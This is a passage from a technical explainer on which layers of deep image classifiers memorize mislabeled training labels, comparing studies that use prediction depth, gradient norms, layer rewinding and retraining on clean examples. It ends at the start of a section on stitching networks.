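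The experiment is an imperfect counterexample because the network that settled late was also much less accurate, at 69.5% where guessing would give 50%. It may have fitted more of its horse and deer images individually, which the leave-one-out definition would count as memorization. Baldock and colleagues say that many unknown factors may have contributed. Still, the result means that a high depth alone can't be read as evidence that a label is wrong.

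Early settling also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned a general rule. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) compared prediction depth in VGG-16 with the judgments of about fifty people per image on the CIFAR-10 test set. Some images that people found hard to classify settled early and correctly because the training set contained very similar pictures, which Meng and colleagues describe as overfitting. Other images were easy for people but settled late, often because of a cluttered background or text in the picture.

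### Does late settling mean late computation?

The vote changes when an image crosses from one neighborhood into another, but several layers may have helped to move it there. Suppose a network's first layer shifts the mislabeled frog 5% of the way from the frogs to the trucks, and each later layer doubles the shift, to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If the vote flips at the halfway point, the prediction depth is 5, even though layers 2 to 4 doubled the shift just as layer 5 did, and all four depended on the initial shift in layer 1.

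Researchers who read predictions from the middle layers of language models face the same difficulty. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that these readings show what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses, and that later layers may rely on information that does not appear as a top prediction. A weak "truck" signal that loses the vote in layer 2 is one example.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) showed that the layer at which image-specific information becomes readable can change. They trained a twelve-layer vision transformer on ImageNet with its normal labels. They also gave each image a random label, one of 100,000, and attached a linear probe to each layer to predict that label. They trained only the probes, not the network, on the random labels.

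A probe on the first layer's output could predict almost none of the random labels. Accuracy increased with depth, reaching about 70% for a probe on the network's final features. Training on the normal labels had made the late representations distinct enough for a linear probe to learn an arbitrary label for most images. But the weights linking each image to its random label were in the probe, so a probe can predict a label from a late layer even if the network never stored that label.

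Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that trained the network to make the random labels unreadable at layer 12. The probe's accuracy fell in layers 10 to 12 but rose in layers 2 to 6. The network's ability to classify images correctly also moved to earlier layers. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network began converting image-specific details into class information in earlier layers, where the penalty on the last layer did not apply.

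These probes have their own trained weights, unlike a vote among neighbors, and the random labels were extra ones that the network never had to output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that prediction depths for mislabeled images would shift similarly. But it makes it unlikely that depth in the network determines where image-specific information appears, since changing the training objective moved that information.

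### Does late computation mean late storage?

Even if the network first produces the wrong label in a late layer, the weights that make this possible may be in an early one. In the toy network, the mislabeled example has a prediction depth of 2, but layer 1 is just as necessary as layer 2 for the wrong label.

The gap is wider if the toy network's layer 2 multiplies h2 by −20 from the start of training. That weight has no effect as long as h2 is 0 for every example. To memorize the wrong label, the network then only has to change the layer 1 weight that connects d to h2, from 0 to 0.1. Everything it learns about the mislabeled example goes into layer 1, but the prediction depth is still 2.

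This version ends up with exactly the same weights as the original, in which both layers changed, so no measurement on the finished network can distinguish the two, whether it uses neighbors, linear probes or manifold capacity. Telling them apart requires comparing the finished weights with earlier ones.

This argument doesn't establish that late layers store wrong labels, though that could still be true of real networks. Some direct evidence counts against it as a general rule. Maini and colleagues found that resetting the final layers to earlier checkpoints had little effect on memorized labels, and *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) found early layers more important than late ones in language classifiers.

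Baldock and colleagues "expressly do not claim" that lowering prediction depth is all a network needs for good accuracy, and they would not expect a network with frozen later layers to generalize well. Freezing those layers would prevent them from learning wrong labels, but also from learning anything useful about the classes. Prediction depth does not measure the updates each layer receives during training, so it cannot show whether mislabeled examples change the late layers more than the early ones.

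## How strongly mislabeled examples change each layer

Training uses the gradient to update each layer's weights. If a network learned wrong labels mainly in its late layers, one might expect mislabeled examples to contribute much of the gradient in those layers and little in the early ones.

An experimenter can measure how strongly mislabeled examples affect a layer by computing the loss on the clean and mislabeled examples separately, then taking the gradient of each loss with respect to that layer's weights. Each gradient has one number per weight, and its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) measures how strongly that group of examples would change the layer's weights. Maini and colleagues divided each norm by the square root of the number of weights in the layer to compare layers of different sizes.

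For a single example, the gradient in layer l has two factors:

gradient in layer l = (sensitivity of the class scores to layer l's weights) × (p − y),

where p lists the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. As *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* points out, a wrong label affects the gradient only through the error, p − y. That error is the same for every layer, so an example that the network gets badly wrong pushes on all the layers that affect its scores.

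### Gradients do reach the early layers

One explanation for memorization in later layers is that gradients vanish on their way back through the network. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and multiplies it by each layer's derivatives in turn. If most of these factors are below 1, the gradient is small by the time it reaches the first layers. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), a paper on finding mislabeled training data, calls this the simplest explanation of why later layers overfit to wrong labels.

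Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradient norm in each layer of VGG-16 during training and found that it became small in the early layers only well after the network had memorized the shuffled labels. Vanishing gradients therefore can't explain why the mislabeled images regrouped only in the last layers. The explanation would be weak anyway, because vanishing gradients would also keep the early layers from learning much about the clean images.

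### Why random labels nearly cancel at first

Stephenson and colleagues derived the early cancellation of random labels by splitting the loss into two terms. If s_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the training set, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −⟨Σ_c y_c(x) s_c(x)⟩ + ⟨log Σ_c exp s_c(x)⟩.

Only the first term contains the labels. Its gradient is the label-dependent part, and the gradient of the second term is the label-independent part. For the last layer, let w_cb be the weight from neuron b to the score of class c, a_b(x) the neuron's activation, and ā_b its average over the training set. When the classes are equally common in the labels and in the average prediction, the two parts are

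- label-dependent: −⟨y_c(x) (a_b(x) − ā_b)⟩
- label-independent: +⟨p_c(x) (a_b(x) − ā_b)⟩

Suppose neuron b responds to round shapes and c is the class "apple". At the start of training, the two parts behave as follows:

1. The untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so p_c(x) is nearly constant. The neuron's deviations from its own average then sum to about zero, and the label-independent part is small for clean and shuffled images alike.
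2. Real apples mostly activate the neuron more than the average image does, so clean images produce a large label-dependent part.
3. The images that drew the label "apple" at random are a cross-section of the whole dataset, so their deviations nearly cancel.
4. Only sampling error remains, and it shrinks as 1/√n for n images per label. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels shuffled, about 250 images draw each label, which leaves about 1/√250, or 6%, of a typical image's deviation.

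*Coherent Gradients* (2020) bases a general account of learning on the same arithmetic. The sum of m gradients of equal length is m times as long as each one if they are aligned, but only √m times as long if they are perpendicular to one another.

The measurements in VGG-16 agreed with the derivation. Early in training, the label-dependent gradient was close to zero for images with shuffled labels and much larger for clean images.

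But near initialization, random labels cancel in every layer, not just the last, because the network is approximately linear and the sensitivity factor for a given layer is about the same for every image. The argument therefore explains why networks learn wrong labels late in training, but not why those labels show up in the later layers. Stephenson and colleagues list the similar size of gradients in early and late layers among the surprises that need further work.

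Networks do not always fit clean labels first, either. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the answers replaced by wrong ones. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. This is consistent with the cancellation argument, because pairs of numbers with the same correct answer have no simple feature in common, so their clean gradients add up only a little. Liu and Lu saw a similar early order on MNIST when they computed each update from the whole training set. That result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because images of the same digit do share features.

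### Gradient accounting

Maini and colleagues compared the full gradients of mislabeled and clean examples. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class, and averaged the results over three runs. In every layer, including the last, the 5,000 mislabeled images contributed about as much gradient norm as the 45,000 clean ones combined, or about nine times as much per image.

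The same spread over layers appeared in ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, on MNIST and SVHN, and at noise rates of 5% and 20%. In tests on CIFAR-10 with noise rates from 1% to 99%, the mislabeled images contributed only slightly less than the clean images even at 1%.

Maini and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the average clean gradient and the average mislabeled gradient, which ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). In every layer, it stayed below −0.75 for most of epochs 10 to 30, when they say the memorization happened. They took this as a sign that learning wrong labels harms the learning of correct ones. However, they also report that accuracy on the mislabeled images stayed below 20% until epoch 30, so much of the memorization may have happened later.

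In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) had already found that gradients were larger on noisy examples than on clean ones, and that the two sets of gradients opposed each other early in training. They used VGG-11 and a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and did not analyze the layers separately.

### Two phases of training

Stephenson and colleagues found that shuffled images contribute almost nothing at first, and Maini and colleagues found that mislabeled images contribute as much as all the clean ones. Both can be true because the error p − y changes as the network learns. For example, if 100 of 1,000 frog pictures in CIFAR-10 have a wrong label and the network can't yet tell them from the others, it gives all 1,000 the same probability of being a frog. Each picture then pushes the "frog" score up or down by the size of its error.

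| Probability given to "frog" | 900 clean frogs | 100 mislabeled frogs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (untrained network) | up by 0.9 each, 810 in total | down by 0.1 each, 10 in total |
| 90% (class learned) | up by 0.1 each, 90 in total | down by 0.9 each, 90 in total |

In the untrained network, the clean frogs outweigh the mislabeled ones by 81 to 1. If the labels were shuffled as in Stephenson and colleagues' work, about 10 of the 100 would get the label "frog" again and push up by 0.9 each, exactly canceling the push from the other 90. Once the network has learned the class, the clean frogs have little error left, and the two groups push equally hard in opposite directions. *Early-Learning Regularization* proves a version of this shift for a linear classifier with two classes. During early learning, errors shrink on clean examples and grow on mislabeled ones, until the mislabeled examples dominate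 the gradient.

Training phase alone may still reconcile the studies, even though Maini and colleagues report nearly equal norms throughout training. They averaged the norms over blocks of five epochs, and with batches of 512 images, the first block covers nearly 500 updates. The network may have left its initial state after a small fraction of those updates, so the average could hide a brief early difference. Stephenson and colleagues used small learning rates and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, so their early phase probably lasted longer.

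The two groups also measured different quantities. Stephenson and colleagues' near-zero value is for only the label-dependent part of the gradient, while Maini and colleagues also included the label-independent part. When the network classifies a mislabeled frog as a frog, the label-independent part pushes it away from that answer. In VGG-16, this part was larger than the label-dependent part for shuffled images early in training.

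### A push is not a stored label

The second row of the table reproduces Maini and colleagues' main results. The clean and mislabeled gradients are equal in total size and opposite in direction, and each mislabeled image's gradient is nine times as large as a clean image's. But the network in that row has memorized nothing. It gives every frog image a 90% probability of being a frog, which minimizes the loss when 10% of frogs carry other labels. At that minimum, the clean and mislabeled gradients must cancel in every layer, wherever the network later stores the wrong labels. The gradients in real networks never cancel exactly, but the total gradient that Maini and colleagues measured was much smaller than either of its two components, so the comparison is fair.

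This gradient accounting shows that mislabeled examples affect the early layers, but it is much weaker evidence that those layers store anything about the examples. The sum of the gradients from mislabeled and correctly labeled examples determines how a layer's weights change, so the weights stay the same where the two gradients cancel.

In the toy network from the beginning, for example, the redundant third layer just multiplies the output by c. Suppose that c is 1, the first two layers haven't yet memorized the wrong label, and we train with the two-class form of cross-entropy. The mislabeled example then pushes c down with a strength of 0.73, and each clean example pushes it up with a strength of 0.27. By gradient norm, the mislabeled example has nearly three times as much influence on this layer as a clean one, even though the layer can't store anything about a particular example.

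Memorization depends on the part of the mislabeled gradient that clean examples do not oppose, even if that part is small. In the toy network, it is the gradient on the weight from d to h2, since d is 0 for every clean example. Similarly, in the proof in *Early-Learning Regularization*, the linear classifier memorizes by moving in directions perpendicular to the one that separates the true classes. A norm for a whole layer combines the unopposed part with the parts that cancel. Maini and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that clean and mislabeled gradients can oppose each other across a layer without doing so in each of its neurons.

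Gradient size affects memorization in the network as a whole. Jastrzębski and colleagues penalized the gradient norm, computed with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The penalty narrowed the gap between noisy and clean gradient norms and slowed the learning of wrong labels more than correct ones. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels randomized, it raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 30% to 51%. But it acted on all layers together, so the experiment doesn't show which layers mattered. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* tested gradients on language classifiers where it was known which layers memorized, and found that gradients were poor at identifying those layers.

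### The spread of last-layer gradients

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, studied how many different directions the gradients of single examples point in, instead of how long they are. They used only the last layer, where the gradient of example i is every product of an entry of its error, pᵢ − yᵢ, with an entry of its final representation (plus a constant 1 for the bias). They subtracted the average gradient and computed the share q_k of the remaining variation that lies along each principal direction k. The effective rank is

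exp(−Σ q_k log q_k).

If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10, and if it all lies along one, it is 1.

Bathula and Joshi trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with half the labels wrong. The effective rank rose as the networks began to memorize and fell once they had fitted the wrong labels. In ResNet-18, the peak came at about epoch 52, and its height increased with the noise rate, from 29 with clean labels to 63 at 20% noise and 97 at 60%.

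They then removed one example at a time from the calculation at the peak, without retraining the network, to find which ones raised the effective rank most. In ResNet-18, 95 of the top 100 were mislabeled, compared with 69 in the vision transformer. On CIFAR-10N, where the label errors come from human annotators, 94 of the top 100 were mislabeled, although only about 40% of all the images had wrong labels. Difficulty does not seem to explain this, because clean images with a high loss had a slightly negative average effect, while mislabeled images that the network had already memorized had by far the largest average effect. The measure separates the two groups less well outside the top ranks. In the synthetic-noise experiments, a randomly chosen mislabeled image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one between 60% and 81% of the time, depending on the network and dataset.

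The study gives good evidence about when memorization happens and which examples are involved. It doesn't show where memorization happens, because it measures only the last layer, and the gradient there depends on a representation and an error that are both affected by the rest of the network. If we froze the last layer at its starting weights, all the memorization would have to happen in earlier layers, but we could still compute gradients for the frozen weights. The errors on mislabeled images would still grow while the network learned the true classes and shrink as it fitted the wrong labels, so the effective rank might well rise and fall in much the same way even though the last layer hadn't changed.

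## Rewinding one layer to an earlier epoch

In one version of the toy network, only layer 1 changes during memorization. Resetting one layer at a time to its earlier weights reveals this, which no measurement on the finished network can do. Resetting layer 1 removes the wrong label, while resetting layer 2 changes nothing.

In a real network, every layer keeps changing during training, and both clean and mislabeled examples contribute to those changes. This makes the effects of rewinding a layer harder to interpret. Two studies that rewound layers in networks with memorized wrong labels have conflicting results for the last layers.

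### The procedure

Let θₗ(t) be the weights of layer l after epoch t, in a network with L layers trained for T epochs.

1. Save a checkpoint before training (epoch 0) and after every epoch.
2. Choose a layer l and an earlier epoch e.
3. Build a mixed network with the weights θ₁(T), …, θₗ₋₁(T), θₗ(e), θₗ₊₁(T), …, θ_L(T).
4. Without training it any further, run a set of images S through it and record its accuracy, A(l, e).
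5. Repeat for other layers and epochs, and compare each A(l, e) with the accuracy of the finished network on the same images.

The test measures generalization when S contains test images scored against their true labels, and memorization when S contains mislabeled training images scored against their given labels.

### Critical and robust layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced this procedure in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They called a layer critical if resetting it to its random starting weights greatly reduced the network's accuracy on test images, and robust if resetting it made almost no difference. They set no exact threshold because the two kinds of layer differed sharply in their networks. The 2022 journal version keeps the same division.

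A perceptron with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, had one critical layer, the first. Resetting any one of the other layers to its starting weights barely hurt the network's performance. The later layers became more robust as the perceptrons got wider, but this trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task. VGG networks also had critical early layers and robust late ones.

ResNets had critical layers at several depths. These networks consist of blocks, most of which add their output to an unchanged copy of their input, so information can bypass a block. The critical layers tended to be in the first block of each stage, which changes the shape of its input and so can't pass on an exact copy. In ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, resetting one of the other blocks raised the test error from 8.54% to only 8.74% on average. On ImageNet, more of the blocks in the smaller ResNets were critical.

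How far a layer's weights moved during training did not reliably predict whether the layer was critical. In the MNIST perceptron, the two had no obvious relation. In VGG-16, the late layers' weights moved less on average, but some individual weights moved a long way, and the layers were still robust.

All of these networks learned their datasets' original labels. The 2019 paper has no experiment with random labels, so it doesn't directly show where a network memorizes them. It does contain two warnings about the method.

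A robust layer may still be indispensable. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer gave a layer of the MNIST perceptron new random weights instead of its own starting weights, accuracy fell to chance, whichever layer they chose. The starting weights contain no information about the training data, but the other layers had adapted to those particular random values.

The other concerns batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each neuron's activations by their average and spread. Most of the networks in the paper did not use it. When VGG-16 used it, none of its layers was robust any more. A likely reason is that the finished network uses averages recorded with its trained weights, which no longer match the activations after a layer is rewound. This matters for both studies of wrong labels, because Stephenson and colleagues used batch normalization in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and Maini and colleagues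 used it in ResNet-9.

### Restored test accuracy in VGG-16

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 with shuffled labels. They reasoned that if memorization happens mostly in the late layers, changing only those layers should undo it. They then rewound the convolutional layers one at a time and left the three final linear layers as trained.

Rewinding only the last convolutional layer gave the network more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best checkpoint from early in training. Rewinding a late layer worked best with weights from fairly early epochs, and test accuracy fell with weights from later ones. Rewinding an early layer never improved test accuracy, which rose steadily toward the finished network's as the weights came from later epochs. Runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern.

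The paper doesn't state the noise rate for this experiment. It was probably 50%, as in the other main VGG-16 experiments, but the figure showing this experiment also includes a ResNet-18 experiment with 10% noise. At 50%, the network would have had to learn about 24,750 wrong labels, since one shuffled label in 100 is correct by chance.

"More than 90%" describes the accuracy reached relative to the best test accuracy, so the share of lost accuracy recovered depends on how far accuracy had fallen. A return to 90% would recover half of the lost accuracy if memorization had cut test accuracy to 80% of its best value, and four fifths if it had cut it to 50%.

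AlexNet and ResNet-18 gave similar results. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant fraction of the lost test accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect, and the last layer classified new images best with its random weights from epoch 0. This suggests that the layer contributed little to general recognition by the end of training, and that the recovery came from removing its trained weights rather than restoring useful older ones.

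In the same experiment, however, Stephenson and colleagues found that the early layers took longer to settle than the late ones when judged by training accuracy, although the early representations settled first. The early layers therefore kept changing in ways the finished network depended on, even while the arrangement of the classes in them stayed nearly the same. Some of those changes may have helped the network memorize, or the later layers may just have adjusted to a slow drift in the early ones.

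Training accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because it combines clean and mislabeled images. With half the labels wrong, a training accuracy of 50% could mean that the network still fits every correct label and no wrong ones, or that it fits half of each.

### Surviving wrong labels in ResNets and a transformer

Maini and colleagues rewound ResNet-9 to earlier epochs one layer at a time, and ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer one group of layers at a time. Each group in ResNet-50 is one of its four stages. They measured accuracy separately on clean and mislabeled training images, using the same training setup as in their gradient accounting, including 10% label noise.

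On CIFAR-10, rewinding the final layers barely lowered the accuracy on mislabeled images. The critical layers were at different depths in the three architectures, and were largely the same layers that the networks needed for clean images. In ResNet-50, the most critical stage for mislabeled images also depended on the dataset. It was the third stage on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it was the fourth, the last stage before the classifier. The finding that the final layers matter little therefore holds for most of the results, with at least one exception.

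They also repeated the experiment on SVHN and at noise rates of 5% and 20%. In addition, they rewound layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 without added noise and tested the networks on atypical images, which a network is unlikely to get right unless it trains on them. Memorization of these images was also spread over various layers.

What the main result shows depends on when the networks memorized the wrong labels. The paper gives the two accounts mentioned earlier, one placing this between epochs 10 and 30 and the other mostly after epoch 30. If accuracy on the mislabeled images was still below 20% at epoch 30, a last layer rewound to epoch 25 predates most of the memorization, and its later changes were not needed for the wrong labels to survive. If the network had memorized most of the wrong labels by epoch 30, the layer from epoch 25 could already contain much of what it contributed,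 and only a checkpoint from before epoch 10 would be a fair test. The 20% figure is more specific, so it is probably the better guide. Maini and colleagues give the earlier dates in their own summary of the work, but they also write there that the wrong labels survived when the last layers were rewound to a point before the network had learned them.

### Why the results differ

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
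|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Noise rate | Probably 50% | 10%, also 5% and 20% |
| Architecture | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Training | 1,000 epochs, Adam, batches of 1,024 | 50 epochs, stochastic gradient descent, batches of 512 |
| Regularization | No weight decay; dropout in VGG-16's linear layers | None named |
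| Rewound at one time | One layer | One layer or one group of layers |
| Outcome | Accuracy on test images and on the whole training set | Accuracy on clean and on mislabeled training images |

The most important difference is the outcome, because both results could be true of a single network. Suppose that, before memorization, a network scores the true class of every image above every other class by a margin of 1. Memorization then subtracts 3 from the margin of a mislabeled training image and, as a side effect, 1.5 from the margin of a new image. Both margins are now negative, so the network misclassifies both images. Suppose that rewinding the last convolutional layer halves both subtractions.

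| Image | Before memorization | After memorization | After rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled training image | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| New image | 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |

Test accuracy recovers, but the network still gives the mislabeled image its wrong label. Stephenson and colleagues would report that rewinding had undone the effects of memorization, while Maini and colleagues would report that the layer was not critical for it. The example assumes that memorization changes the margins of mislabeled training images more than those of new images, which is likely, because training acts directly on the training images. Recovery on new images is also less surprising given that Ketha and Ramaswamy found that even the hidden layers of a memorizing network often kept the classes of new images well separated.

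Maini and colleagues nevertheless say their work challenges the belief that reverting the last layers restores generalization. Their rewinding experiment doesn't test that belief, because they didn't measure test accuracy after rewinding. The recovery of test accuracy in VGG-16 also doesn't show that the network had stopped fitting the wrong labels.

The other differences could matter as well, though some explain less than they seem to.

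The noise rate affects how many wrong labels a network has to fit. There were about 24,750 in one study, if its rate was 50%, and 5,000 in the other. Maini and colleagues found the same general pattern at noise rates from 5% to 20%, which makes a reversal at 50% less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Skip connections alone can't explain the disagreement. They let a ResNet pass information around a rewound block, which VGG-16 can't do, but rewinding late layers restored test accuracy in ResNet-18 too.

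Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. VGG-16 used it on two of its three linear layers, which may have made them less suitable for memorizing single images and shifted more of that memorization to the last convolutional layer. But Stephenson and colleagues list no dropout for AlexNet or ResNet-18, and they saw the effect in those networks too.

The studies differed most in training length. The VGG-16 run had about 49,000 updates (49 per epoch), while the runs of Maini and colleagues had about 4,900. The studies also used different step sizes and training algorithms. A network might first fit wrong labels by changing many layers and then, over tens of thousands of further updates, come to depend more on the last layers. This is speculation that neither study tested.

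If anything, rewinding whole groups of layers makes the disagreement harder to explain. Rewinding an entire stage of ResNet-50 removes more of what the network has learned than rewinding one layer, so it should also remove more of the memorized wrong labels.

Of these factors, Maini and colleagues varied the dataset, architecture and noise rate, and Stephenson and colleagues varied the architecture. Neither used the other's outcome measure or varied the length of training while keeping the other factors fixed. The most useful missing measurement is how many mislabeled training images keep their given label when the last convolutional layer of the same VGG-16 is rewound. This would take little compute because it needs no new training.

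### From a lost label to a stored one

If rewinding a layer removes a wrong label, that does not necessarily mean the layer stored it. For a frog mislabeled "truck", rewinding has three possible outcomes, which support different conclusions.

| Answer for the mislabeled frog | Clean images | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still "truck" | Mostly correct | The layer's changes since epoch e were not needed, or another layer duplicates them |
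| "Frog" | Mostly correct | The wrong label probably depended on those changes |
| Any answer but "truck" | Often misclassified | The mixed network is damaged, and little follows about the label |

Accuracy on mislabeled images falls in both of the last two rows, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Maini and colleagues could tell a general breakdown from a specific loss by also checking accuracy on clean images. Their critical layers mostly belong in the last row, because the networks needed them for clean images too. Those layers are therefore weak evidence about where the wrong labels are stored. The fact that the networks still predicted the wrong labels after the final layers were rewound is more informative.

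Rewinding a layer can cause this kind of damage even if the layer has learned nothing new between the two checkpoints. For example, suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers, a and b, computes b·a·x − 1, and answers "frog" when the result is positive. At epoch 10, a is 1 and b is 2. At epoch 50, a is 4 and b is 0.5. Both versions compute 2x − 1 and answer "frog" for x = 1. If we rewind only the first layer to epoch 10, the network computes 0.5x − 1, which is −0.5, and the answer changes. If we rewind only the second, it computes 8x − 1, and the answer stays the same. Rewinding therefore makes the first layer look critical and the second look robust, even though the network computes the same function at both epochs.

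Zhang, Bengio and Singer saw a sign of such mismatches in ResNets trained with batch normalization and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Rewinding a layer to epoch 1 could do more harm than rewinding it to its untrained weights at epoch 0, which should not happen if rewinding only deleted what the layer had learned. They point out that a few layers had moved very far from their starting weights by epoch 1, which may explain the damage.

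This objection applies less to the VGG-16 result, because a mismatch between layers normally lowers test accuracy, and rewinding the last convolutional layer raised it. Still, memory of the wrong labels may depend on finer details of the activations than recognition of the true classes does, so almost any moderate disturbance near the output would weaken that memory first. A good control would be to add random noise to that layer's original weights, matching the size of the change made by rewinding. Rewinding the early layers is a partial control, since it never improved test accuracy, but a disturbance there passes through many more layers and may do more general damage.

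The VGG-16 experiment doesn't rule out a role for the early layers in memorizing wrong labels. In the toy network, restoring either layer removed the wrong label because the signal had to pass through both. An early layer of VGG-16 might be just as necessary for the wrong labels as the last one. But rewinding it also changes the input to every later layer, including information the network needs for clean images, and the resulting loss of test accuracy would hide any benefit from removing the wrong labels. The experiment supports the claim that changes in the last convolutional layer were necessary for much of the damage to test accuracy, but it doesn't show that they were sufficient or that they were the only necessary changes.

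A network may still predict the wrong label after a layer is rewound, even if that layer helped memorize it, because another layer may contain the same information. Suppose the true class of a mislabeled image would have a margin of 1, but two blocks of a ResNet each subtract 2 from it, leaving −3. Rewinding either block alone raises the margin only to −1, so the network still predicts the wrong label and neither block looks important. Rewinding both brings the margin back to 1.

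Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that single-layer results do not combine this way for ordinary classification. In a perceptron with five hidden layers, any one layer above the first could be reset to its starting weights with little effect on accuracy, but resetting all of them together ruined it. Resetting alternate layers reduced accuracy much less. The deeper ResNets behaved similarly, and about half of the network could be reset at once if the blocks were chosen carefully.

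Duplication could therefore explain why the networks of Maini and colleagues kept predicting the wrong labels when the final layers were rewound one at a time. Rewinding a whole stage of ResNet-50 reveals duplicates within that stage, but not a copy in the stage before it. Finding such a copy would require rewinding the last layers together, but the more layers one rewinds, the closer the mixed network comes to the old checkpoint, which had not yet memorized the labels in any layer.

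## Retraining, and joining noisy and clean networks

A rewound layer may no longer match the layers around it, and the resulting damage can look like the loss of a memorized label. Retraining the layer repairs the match. If it trains only on clean examples, it can't learn the wrong labels from the data, so any that come back must depend on information in the rest of the network.

### Retraining one layer

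Maini and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-9 with 10% label noise. They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the other layers' weights, and trained the reset layer on the clean examples for up to 20 epochs. Batch normalization kept updating its recorded averages during this training, so the averages could adjust to the new activations, which they can't do after simple rewinding. They also tracked how often the whole network gave the mislabeled images their wrong labels. A network with no trace of those labels would do so for about one image in ten if its predictions were random, and for almost none if it classified the images correctly.

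After most layers were retrained on correctly labeled images, the network again predicted almost all of the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, every layer except layers 4 and 5, including the last few, could be retrained this way and still reach 100% accuracy on the mislabeled images, measured against their wrong labels. For example, the network again classified a frog mislabeled "truck" as a truck, although the retrained layer had trained only on frogs labeled "frog" and trucks labeled "truck". Maini and colleagues call such a layer redundant for memorization.

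The wrong labels can still influence the retrained layer indirectly, because its gradients pass back through the frozen layers above it, which trained on the mislabeled images. But any information that reaches the layer this way was already stored in the other layers, so the conclusion holds.

The final-layer result also helps answer whether an apple labeled "chair" ends up near real chairs, which manifold capacity did not settle. If a final layer trained only on correctly labeled images classifies that apple as a chair, the apple's representation must already lie on the chairs' side of the boundary. In ResNet-9, at least, most of the memorization seems to happen before the final layer.

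### Why only success is informative

In the toy network, training on clean examples could not restore either of the layers that produced the wrong label, because the input that marked the mislabeled example was 0 in every clean example. Real images have more features in common. The patch of background that helps to single out one frog will resemble something in other pictures, and training on those pictures can correct how a layer responds to it.

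Suppose a layer receives two numbers, u and v, from the frozen layers below it. It outputs u + w·v, and the sign of the output determines the predicted class. Retraining changes only w.

| Example | (u, v) | Label | Output at w = 0 (reset) | Output at w = −0.8 | Output at w = −2 (before the reset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | (−0.5, −1) | +1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
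| Clean | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mislabeled, true class +1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |

After the reset, the network misclassifies one clean example and gives the mislabeled example its true class. Training on the clean examples lowers w, because the network classifies the misclassified one correctly only when w is below −0.5. If w falls below −1, the network predicts the wrong label for the mislabeled example again, so stopping at −0.8 gets every clean example right without bringing back the wrong label.

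The frozen layers hold the same information whether or not retraining a layer on clean examples recovers a mislabeled example's label. Successful retraining shows that the label can be recovered without anything the layer learned from the mislabeled examples. Maini and colleagues draw no conclusion when retraining fails, because clean examples alone do not determine which solution the training finds, so a failure can't show that the layer had stored the label.

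When layer 5 of the MNIST network was retrained, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% (more than 4,200 of the 6,000 images), then fell below 10% by the end. The peak shows that the other layers held enough information to reproduce most of the wrong labels, though the final figure alone might suggest that layer 5 had stored nearly all of them. Using the best epoch is fair here because a network without that information would have almost no chance of matching 70% of random labels at any epoch. Maini and colleagues observed similar rises and falls in tests on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN at noise rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

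However, they do not always follow their own rule. The paper's appendix and their summary of the work both describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorization, on the grounds that the other layers passed the test. A failed retraining doesn't show that a layer is important, and the 70% peak for layer 5 on MNIST is evidence against it. The two layers may still contribute more than the rest. Retraining them many times with different settings would help. One run that restored the wrong labels would settle the question, while repeated failure would at least make the suspicion more plausible.

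Maini and colleagues also trained networks without added noise, then retrained each layer on typical images only. Whichever layer they retrained, the network could reach 100% accuracy on the atypical images, which the retraining had left out. They concluded that memorization of atypical images is even more dispersed than memorization of wrong labels.

### Layers that are redundant only one at a time

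A layer is redundant if the other layers are enough without what it had learned, so a redundant layer may still have learned something. Two ResNet blocks that duplicate each other's contribution, as in the rewinding example, would both pass the retraining test.

So nearly every layer could be redundant and still take part in memorization. Testing this requires changing several layers together. One could reset the first two layers of the noisy network and retrain both on clean examples, then do the same with the first three, and so on, until the wrong labels stopped coming back. Each time the labels came back, the test would rule out a larger part of the network as the only place where they are stored, though the result would still be ambiguous if they didn't. Another approach is to take several consecutive layers from a network that never trained on wrong labels.

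### How stitching works

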